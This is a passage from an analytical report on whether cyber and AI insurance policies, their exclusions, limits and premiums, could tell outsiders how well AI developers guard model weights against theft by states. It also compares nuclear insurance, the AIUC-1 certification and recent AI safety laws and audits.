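The developer might take its service offline while it removed the hackers and changed its passwords. Tokio Marine HCC covers income lost in a voluntary shutdown if an executive reasonably believes the shutdown is necessary to limit the economic effects of a breach. Coalition covers it only if Coalition consented beforehand and the shutdown is meant to reduce a loss that the policy covers. A shutdown to protect the remaining secrets might not qualify, because the policy does not cover their value.

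A shutdown could cost far more than the investigation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $183 million a day. Policies pay for lost profit and continuing expenses, not all lost revenue. Even if only half the revenue counted, a developer of that size would use up a $100 million limit in just over a day after the waiting period (eight hours in Barton's policy).

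The developer could also lose customers if the theft became public. Coalition covers lost profit for 180 days, starting two weeks after the first damaging report, but only if the loss results "solely and directly" from publicity. This might include profit lost because customers no longer trusted the developer, but not profit lost because they switched to a cheaper service running the stolen weights. If the developer kept the theft secret, it would have no publicity loss to claim.

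### If someone uses the stolen model to hurt others

Suppose that a year later, criminals who got the stolen model from the state use it to help empty thousands of bank accounts. The banks cannot find the criminals, and foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits over such losses. The banks therefore sue the developer, which has money to pay damages, for failing to protect the weights.

It is very uncertain whether victims of crimes committed with a stolen model would win a lawsuit against its developer. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that its security was unreasonable, and that the criminals used this model. They would also have to show that the model made a difference, which would be hard if the criminals could have used another one. Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between carelessness and harm. They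 may decide otherwise when the careless party should have guarded against that kind of crime, which could be the case for the theft and misuse of weights.

The NotPetya attack spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Because the American government has broad immunity from lawsuits, courts had little opportunity to decide whether the careless owner of a stolen digital weapon must compensate its victims.

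Both cyber policies would probably cover the banks' claims, since the policies pay damages and legal defence costs when someone sues the policyholder over a security failure. The insurer might spend tens of millions of dollars on lawyers even if the developer won, and those costs count towards the limit.

Neither policy would pay if the stolen model helped someone make a weapon that injured people, because both exclude bodily injury. Tokio Marine HCC's policy also excludes damage to physical property. These exclusions greatly reduce what a cyber insurer could lose, because negligence law most readily compensates people for injury and physical damage, and often refuses compensation for the purely financial losses that cyber policies cover. A general liability policy might pay for the injuries, unless its insurer had added an exclusion for cyberattacks or AI.

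Contracts could make the developer liable where negligence law would not. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a maximum. The terms of those contracts determine whether any of the indemnities would apply to a theft. Both cyber wordings generally exclude liability that exists only because the policyholder agreed to it, with exceptions for some promises to keep other people's information confidential.

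If a listed developer's share price fell after it disclosed a theft, shareholders might also sue, arguing that its executives had exaggerated its security. Cyber policies generally exclude such claims, and companies buy directors' and officers' insurance for them. Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for this insurance are rising. Directors' and officers' insurers could lose a lot of money after a theft, but the lawsuit would be about what executives told investors, so a developer that admitted its weaknesses might be a safer customer than a better-protected one that exaggerated its security.

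### Lawsuits that arrive years later

Liability policies of this kind cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the break-in happened earlier. The banks' lawsuit would therefore fall under the policy the developer held when the banks sued. By then the insurer would know about the theft and could have raised the price, added an exclusion or declined to renew.

The developer could report the theft as a circumstance likely to lead to a claim, so that later lawsuits would fall under the policy it had when it made the report. But Coalition's wording requires the report to identify the potential claimants and describe the potential damages, and a developer whose weights had just been stolen would not know whom the thief would harm, or how. Tokio Marine HCC asks only for the potential nature of the claim, which would be easier to supply.

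Changing insurers could be even worse. Both policies exclude claims over problems that executives knew about, or should have known about, before an agreed date. A new insurer would normally set that date at the start of its own policy, so it would not cover lawsuits over a theft the developer already knew about. Because an insurer can limit its losses after a theft becomes known, it gains less from examining the developer's defences beforehand.

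### Would the state-backed attack exclusions apply?

Copying the weights counts as a cyber operation under the recent model insurance clauses, so whether an exclusion applies depends mainly on whether the theft significantly impaired the United States. This table assumes that the theft was not part of a war and that the insurer can prove the state was responsible.

| Type of clause | No significant impairment | Theft significantly impaired US security |
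|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Not excluded | Excluded |
| 3 or 4 | Not excluded | Excluded if the hackers copied the weights from computers in the United States |
| 5 | Not excluded | Probably not excluded, unless it led to the use of force or broad damage to infrastructure |

An ordinary peacetime theft of the weights would not disrupt banks, hospitals, power stations or the developer's own service, so most permitted wordings would leave the developer's cover intact. Coalition and Tokio Marine HCC both use exclusions that follow the Type 3 pattern.

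An insurer could still argue that the theft harmed American defence. If the armed forces used the model to find enemy targets or protect military networks, an adversary with the weights could run it privately, study its mistakes and learn how to deceive it. Stealing a fighter aircraft's plans can likewise weaken a country without taking any aircraft out of service. Tokio Marine HCC's definition of an impacted state covers one that suffers a "major detrimental impact" on its "security or defence", and does not require anything to stop working.

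This argument might succeed if important military systems depended on the model, but the armed forces could go on using it after the theft. The definition also requires that the cyber operation "has had" a major impact, so the risk that an adversary would exploit the weights in future would probably not be enough. To prove that the harm had already happened, the insurer would need evidence that the government would almost certainly keep secret.

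Not every developer's models have a military role. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer would find it hard to argue that the theft of a model the government had chosen not to use had crippled American defence. The adversary could still use the stolen model to attack American networks, but that would be a separate operation from the theft.

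The location of the stolen copy could matter too. If the developer also kept a copy of the weights in Norway and the hackers took that one, Types 3 and 4 would not exclude the developer's costs, even if the theft had badly damaged American security. They could exclude those costs if the hackers copied the same file from a server in Virginia.

The exclusions are more likely to affect later lawsuits. If the state itself used the stolen model to shut down an electricity grid, that attack could significantly impair a country. Tokio Marine HCC excludes liability arising from such an attack, so its policy would probably not cover the developer if businesses sued over the blackout. The exclusion would not apply to the bank thefts if the criminals were acting for themselves. So the policy would be more likely to pay for moderate harm by criminals than for catastrophic harm by a state.

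### Limits and the sums at stake

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October as it prepared to list on the stock market. The filing warns investors that the company's current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Nolan quotes a further warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, has enough capacity for a catastrophe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also questions whether insurers have enough expertise.

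Companies err on the side of listing too many risks in a prospectus because investors may sue over any they leave out. The passages about insurance concern AI incidents in general, not the theft of weights, and do not state Anthropic's coverage limits. But Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

In October 2025, people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, but another person said the figure was much lower. The cover may not have included theft by a state.

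These limits are tiny compared with the companies' valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a 2026 funding round, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, and *The State of AI* puts OpenAI's most recent valuation at $852 billion. Even the higher figure for OpenAI's cover is less than 0.04 percent of OpenAI's valuation. The average total cyber limit for a large American company, about $120 million, is roughly 0.012 percent of Anthropic's.

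Valuations exaggerate the comparison because a theft would not destroy the whole company, so Mowshowitz's cash figures are more useful. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could easily pay for a $20 million investigation itself. A developer with that much cash might buy cyber insurance because its customers expect it, or might not bother to claim for a theft it would rather keep quiet.

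The developer's own losses may also be much smaller than the harm to others. If the state used the model to attack other countries, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer. Even an insurer that covered all of the developer's losses, including the value of the weights, would have no financial reason to care about harm for which the developer could not be held liable.

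### How much does the insurer stand to lose?

If the developer spends $20 million on investigators and lawyers, the insurer pays $15 million after the $5 million deductible. If there is also a 10 percent chance that later lawsuits use up the remaining $85 million of the limit, the insurer's expected cost rises by $8.5 million, to $23.5 million per theft.

The more a developer's defences change an insurer's expected losses, the more reason the insurer has to examine them. With the same yearly risks as before (4 percent for a weak developer and 1 percent for a strong one), the insurer expects to pay $940,000 a year for the weak developer and $235,000 for the strong one, a difference of $705,000. Other assumptions produce very different results.

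| Assumption | Expected payment for each theft | Yearly difference between weak and strong developers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation covered, 10% chance of lawsuits that use up the limit | $23.5 million | $705,000 |
| The same, with a 1% chance of such lawsuits | $15.9 million | $476,000 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of such lawsuits | $57.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Trade secret exclusion removes the investigation costs, 10% chance of lawsuits that use up the whole limit | $10 million | $300,000 |
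| Type 1 exclusion, and the insurer can prove a state was responsible | Nothing | Nothing |
| For comparison, an attack that halts the service and uses up the limit | $100 million | $3 million |

All these figures assume that somebody discovers the theft. If half of all thefts go undiscovered, the differences for theft fall by half. The chance of successful lawsuits matters most, and it is the hardest to estimate because no court has decided such a case.

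The last row helps explain why insurers ask so much about backups and ransomware. Under these assumptions, an insurer gains more than four times as much from telling strong defences from weak ones when the threat is a halt in service as when it is theft. Some defences, such as prompt patching, help against both, but hardware that limits how fast anyone can copy the weights does little to keep the service running.

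Several insurers would also share the loss. If they divided the $100 million into ten layers of $10 million, the first insurer would pay its full $10 million towards the investigation. The difference between a weak and a strong developer would be worth $300,000 a year to that insurer. An insurer in one of the top eight layers would pay only if the lawsuits succeeded, so the difference would be worth $30,000 a year. Neither amount would probably pay for a thorough examination.

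The firm that examines a customer may not be the one that pays its claims. Coalition arranged Barton's policy and handles its claims, but Allianz bears 50 percent of any loss, the Hartford 30 percent and underwriters at Lloyd's 20 percent. Coalition still has reason to choose customers well, because insurers could stop working with it if its customers made too many claims. But neither Coalition nor the insurers would lose anything by missing weaknesses that led only to undiscovered thefts.

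## What can an insurer's decision tell others about an AI developer's security?

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's insurance policy, but they may learn a few facts about it from a contract, a prospectus or a leak. They might learn that an insurer sold the developer cyber insurance or turned it down. They might also learn the premium, the coverage limit, which safeguards the insurer required or which losses it excluded. Any of these facts could reflect the quality of the developer's defences, but each has other plausible explanations.

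### What outsiders might find out

Outsiders can most easily find out that a developer has a policy. According to CSIS, business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover. A developer may therefore buy insurance to win contracts, and an insurer may sell it to establish itself in a new market. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers often enter such a market by selling limited cover without much analysis and waiting for claims to come in. They may even charge too little to collect data faster. An insurer might therefore accept a developer before it has worked out how to judge one.

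A developer can also apply to several insurers. Suppose each insurer has a 70 percent chance of rejecting a developer with weak security. If ten insurers decide independently, the developer has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that accepts it. Real insurers would often notice the same weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower. An outsider who hears only that the developer bought a policy cannot tell how many insurers refused first.

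Developers do not publish their premiums, and a premium would be hard to interpret anyway. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and occasionally ten times as much for very large and complicated customers. A $100 million limit would usually cost between $50,000 and $500,000 a year, but could cost $5 million. In the earlier example, an insurer expected to pay $235,000 a year for thefts of weights from a strong developer and $940,000 for thefts from a weak one. An outsider who learned that a developer paid $1 million could not tell whether the insurer had considered theft and judged the developer strong, or had not considered theft at all. Market prices, the developer's revenue and its legal disputes could also affect the premium.

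Coverage limits sometimes leak, as OpenAI's reported $300 million limit did, although people disagreed about the amount. The developer may have wanted a low limit. A low limit may also reflect accumulation risk. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer with thousands of customers who rely on one developer's model could face claims from all of them if that model failed, so it may not want to risk much more on the developer itself.

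A high limit is slightly better evidence. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. But a developer can truthfully say it has $100 million of cover when ten insurers each provide $10 million and none of them has a policy of that size.

The safeguards an insurer requires could be the most informative terms of a policy. If an insurer insisted on hardware that limits how fast anyone can copy the weights, outsiders would know that it had thought seriously about theft, but not whether the developer already had the hardware, installed it because of the insurer, or had only promised to install it. Insurers publish some standard requirements, such as Chubb's 45-day deadline for fixing flaws, but the conditions they negotiate with each customer normally stay private.

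Standard exclusions are easier to find. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. Insurers wrote these exclusions for whole classes of customers, so an outsider who found one in a developer's policy would learn nothing about that developer's defences.

Outsiders have a harder time finding out what a particular policy excludes. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on public descriptions because the wording of signed policies is generally not public. They caution that their results show what insurers say they cover, which may differ from what they would pay. An outsider who did obtain the wording could at least check whether the insurer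 would have to pay if a state stole the weights. If the policy excludes both trade secrets and all state-backed attacks, the insurer has little reason to judge whether a state could steal them.

Neither insurers nor developers have much reason to announce a refusal. The refusals that become known may have little to do with security. Trout reports that insurers have balked at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits facing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer has a 20 percent chance of being able to withstand a state attacker. If insurers are wary of the whole industry and refuse 60 percent of strong developers and 70 percent of weak ones, a refusal should lower the estimate only to 18 percent. If they refuse 5 percent of strong developers and 50 percent of weak ones, it should lower the estimate to 2 percent. The outsider would need to know the insurer's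 reasons to tell these cases apart.

### How today's cyber policies measure up

An insurer's decision is informative only if the insurer bears the loss, can observe the relevant defences, changes its terms because of them, and lets others learn those terms. Today's cyber policies partly meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Do today's policies meet it for theft of weights by a state? |
|---|---|
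| The insurer bears the loss | Partly. It may pay for investigators and lawsuits, but not for the weights, and it pays nothing for thefts that nobody discovers. |
| It can observe the defences | Rarely. Forms and scans do not show how a developer stores its weights or whether someone has bribed its staff. |
| What it observes changes its terms | Yes for common safeguards such as multifactor authentication, but not for defences it never examines. |
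| Others can learn the terms | Hardly ever. |

These failures compound one another. An insurer that would lose little from a theft won't pay for a thorough inspection, and without one it cannot offer better terms to developers with stronger security. Today's premiums therefore contain little information about resistance to state attackers, so forcing insurers to publish them would achieve little.

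### Would AI insurance repeat the failures of cyber insurance?

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for harm caused by AI. It is disputed whether these will reward safety better than cyber policies have rewarded security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect the same problems to recur.

Insurers lack data on many cyber incidents. American companies had to report breaches of personal data under state laws, but did not generally have to report ransomware or espionage. Most early cyber policies therefore covered data breaches, the one kind of incident insurers knew something about. Many AI incidents also go unreported, and the victim of an attack may never know whether AI helped to write the malware.

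Insurers could hire a specialist firm to examine an AI company, but brokers and customers would press them to keep the examination short and unintrusive. Even an insurer with good access would struggle to decide what to require, because experts disagree about which safeguards make AI systems safe.

Insurers could investigate incidents to learn which safeguards work, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the insurers' own lawyers sometimes prevent this. After a cyberattack, an insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the attacked company could use the record as evidence. After a theft of model weights, avoiding such a record might save the insurer money on lawsuits but deprive future underwriters of the best available evidence about the developer's defences.

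Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would mostly help AI companies limit their legal liability, perhaps by requiring symbolic safeguards, without making their systems much safer. They prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

Trout agrees that insurance can fail in these ways but thinks governments could design the market to prevent this. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI systems and would benefit if policymakers accepted the argument. AIUC did not fund the research, which Trout completed before joining.

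Trout's first reply is that insurers don't have to wait for accidents, because they can test AI systems directly and cheaply. This works well for risks that come from a model's behaviour, since a tester can send a chatbot thousands of awkward requests and count the bad answers. But those answers would reveal little about how the developer guards the file containing the chatbot's weights.

Trout also argues that insurers can reduce risk even if they cannot accurately compare individual companies. A premium that rises as a company grows makes the company pay for some of the risk of expanding. That could make the industry safer, but it would not help an outsider decide which of two equally large developers is better protected.

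The best evidence for Trout's position comes from insurance against disasters. An insurer that covers rare but enormous losses can't wait for claims to show how risky a customer is, so it has to investigate beforehand. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance that fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced the harm from catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, though it sometimes seems to have made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution.

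The comparison between a leaking tank and theft is imperfect, because a leak will eventually contaminate something that people notice, while a theft may go unnoticed. Trout also acknowledges that insurers have more difficulty preventing deliberate attacks than accidents. When one company improves its defences, attackers may turn to another, and the company may still be exposed through a supplier that hasn't improved its own.

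### The nuclear model

Nuclear insurance comes closest to providing the verdict that outsiders want, because a specialist's assessment of a particular plant affects what its operator pays. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which insures only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects power plants. Its inspectors determine an Engineering Rating Factor for each plant, which ANI uses to set the premium.

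ANI also has a monopoly on some of the cover that American law requires, so an operator cannot respond to a bad inspection by finding a more lenient insurer. The monopoly gives ANI more reason to invest in safety, because no competitor can take a customer that ANI has paid to make safer. Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. How much they deserve is unclear, because government regulators also oversaw the plants.

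Trout proposes something similar for AI, requiring the few leading developers to buy about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Trout thinks insurers would probably not voluntarily sell cover much above $500 million.

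Developers could then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others to be careful. Members could also reduce the mutual's shortage of expertise by lending it their engineers, as nuclear operators have done. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and probably invest more in preventing losses.

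The pool might give outsiders a more honest grade. A mutual would grade its own owners, who might all want to keep a bad grade quiet because a scandal at one developer could hurt the others. Rival developers would also hesitate to show each other's engineers how they protect their most valuable files. A pool would be more independent, but it would have to find its experts elsewhere.

Under either arrangement, outsiders could learn nothing about a developer's security from the fact that it was insured, because every leading developer would have to be insured. Outsiders would need to see the equivalent of ANI's rating, which Trout's outline of the mandate does not require the insurer to publish.

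The mandate would give the insurer a reason to care about stolen weights only if the developer were also liable for what thieves did with them. Trout favours no-fault liability for AI catastrophes, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. No-fault liability matters more if there is only one insurer. When victims must prove carelessness, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, as Trout points out. If every developer stopped at RAND's SL2, for example, none would look careless by comparison.

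Trout would not let developers meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. Companies use them for sensible reasons, such as saving money and sharing less information with outsiders. But the parent bears the captive's losses and controls the people who would judge its security. If a captive insured a developer for $2 billion, outsiders would learn that the group had planned financially for a disaster, but not that anyone independent had examined its defences. The captive's policy would be more informative if an outside reinsurer took on much of the risk and inspected the developer first.

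### What insurers can test in 2026

In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls in areas such as safety, security, reliability and privacy. Companies undergo an annual audit and quarterly technical tests.

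Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says the tests check whether an agent invents facts, leaks data, produces harmful material, uses its tools unsafely or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads (prompt injection). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit companies against the standard.

These tests are useful to a business that wants to let an agent handle its customers' refunds, but they provide little evidence about whether a state could steal a model's weights. The nearest requirement in AIUC-1's *Security*, a summary of the standard, is to protect deployed models, including by scanning for vulnerabilities and checking the model's integrity. An integrity check can detect changes to a model, but copying the weights doesn't change them. Many agents also run on another company's model, so the company with the certificate may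 not hold the weights.

Zeltser questions AIUC's independence. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to use. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they insured unsafe agents. That is a reasonable answer to the extent that AIUC, rather than other insurers, would pay for the losses.

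A company certified under AIUC-1 can add its certificate to its entry in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Outsiders can see which companies have listed a certificate, but they cannot tell whether an unlisted company failed or never applied.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argue that the market will spread such safeguards. Small AI companies need insurance to win contracts, and to get it they must adopt the safeguards that insurers require. Leading developers face less of this pressure. When customers worried about copyright claims, Microsoft promised to protect them itself, while smaller companies bought insurance so they could make similar promises.

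Most of the insurance industry is moving towards excluding AI instead of setting conditions for covering it, which CSIS describes as regulating AI "by withdrawal". The specialist AI policies that exist have limits of at most $25 million to $50 million. CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist. It wants governments to license independent organisations to check.

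One exception is Munich Re, which insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. An insurer can measure how often such a tool makes mistakes, but it cannot easily measure how often a secret attack by a state would succeed.

Another problem is that insurers may not be able to test the most capable models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises a report on this by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos, so insurers could not examine it independently. Pocock, writing for the broker, asks what happens when developers withhold their best models from the people meant to evaluate them.

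Gallagher Re also doubts that the usual benchmarks would help. Leading models score so close to the maximum on some tests that an underwriter cannot distinguish between them. Developers may have trained a model on the test questions. An underwriter also cannot tell from a high score how the model will behave in a real business, or whether many companies using it would suffer failures together. More thorough testing need not be expensive. One independent set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000 to run. But an insurer needs access to the model to test it, and Gallagher Re expects insurers without access to charge higher premiums, offer narrower cover or both.

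An insurer could judge the risk of theft without using the model, by inspecting how the developer stores the weights. But restricted access to the model makes the insurer's terms harder to interpret. If a developer restricts its best model to a few partners and protects the weights extremely well, its insurer may still raise the premium because it cannot test the model's behaviour. An outsider might mistake the increase for a sign of weak security.

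### Do AI laws give insurers a role?

None of the main American measures on advanced AI appears to require insurers to judge a developer's security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

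Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise and assess the developer's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also regulates conflicts of interest and publication of the results. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor therefore has better access than a cyber underwriter usually gets.

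Each developer's safety framework must deal with cybersecurity, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, so a developer whose framework aimed only to stop criminals might pass even if a state could easily steal its weights.

Insurers could still use the audit results. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters consider which standards a customer has been audited against, and use its audit reports where they can. An insurer that relied entirely on a published audit would add little to what outsiders could read for themselves. It would add more if it also inspected the developer and put its own money at risk. An insurer that carried out the Illinois audit itself might break the conflict-of-interest rules if it also sold the developer a policy.

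The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set standards for their controls in January. Until those standards exist, nobody can say whether the auditors will consider theft by a state.

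### What would have to change

An insurer would first need a large financial stake in preventing theft. Suppose a law required a policy that paid $2 billion after any confirmed theft of weights, including theft by a state. If the yearly risk of theft were 4 percent for a weak developer and 1 percent for a strong one, the insurer's expected losses would differ by $60 million a year, or $30 million if half of all thefts went undiscovered. Under today's policies, the difference in the earlier example was only $705,000, even if every theft were discovered.

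If the insurer charged 10 percent of the limit, the policy would cost $200 million a year, only slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A state might also rob five developers in one campaign, which would cost insurers $10 billion. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most around $20 billion, so they might be able to cover even this loss, though it would use up much of their capacity.

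The harder problem is deciding who should receive the money. If the developer received $2 billion after a theft, it would have less reason to prevent one. A public fund for people harmed by stolen models would be a better recipient. But then neither the insurer nor the developer would be keen to look for thefts, because a theft that stayed secret would save the insurer $2 billion and spare the developer a scandal. Somebody else, probably an intelligence agency, would have to help detect thefts.

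The insurer would also need inspectors who could examine the developer's hardware, buildings, suppliers and staff. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. To learn what intelligence agencies know about current attack methods, they would need security clearances, which only a government can grant. Foreign reinsurers might have to accept the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

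Inspection would create new risks. A state could try to bribe an inspector instead of an employee, and a file listing the weaknesses of every leading developer would be worth stealing. Inspectors could reduce the risk of theft by keeping their notes at the developer's site and giving the insurer only a grade, but the insurer's managers would then have less chance to check the inspectors' work.

Realistic attacks would test whether the defences work. Going by RAND's figures, imitating an SL4 operation could cost up to $10 million, which an insurer with $30 million a year at stake might consider worthwhile. An SL5 operation could cost up to $1 billion, so nobody is likely to imitate one in full. Testers could save time by starting with an ordinary employee's access to the network, but they could not lawfully threaten the staff or sabotage an outside supplier.

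A developer that failed such a test would clearly have a problem. Passing would be weaker evidence, especially if the testers were less capable than the state. Suppose 95 percent of strong developers would pass, but so would 70 percent of weak ones. An outsider who thought there was a 20 percent chance that a developer was strong should raise that to only about 25 percent after it passed.

Finally, the insurer would have to publish something. It could state the level of attacker it tested against, the date, the systems covered and the result, without describing any weaknesses. This would cost little to produce, but thieves could use a poor grade to choose a target. The insurer could wait until the developer had fixed the problem, but then the public would not know about the weakness when it mattered most.

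Publication could also expose the insurer to lawsuits. Trout notes that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious work to reduce a customer's risk, which may discourage such work. People harmed after relying on a good grade might also sue. A legislature could protect insurers from these lawsuits, provided insurers still had to pay the $2 billion when a developer they had graded highly lost its weights.
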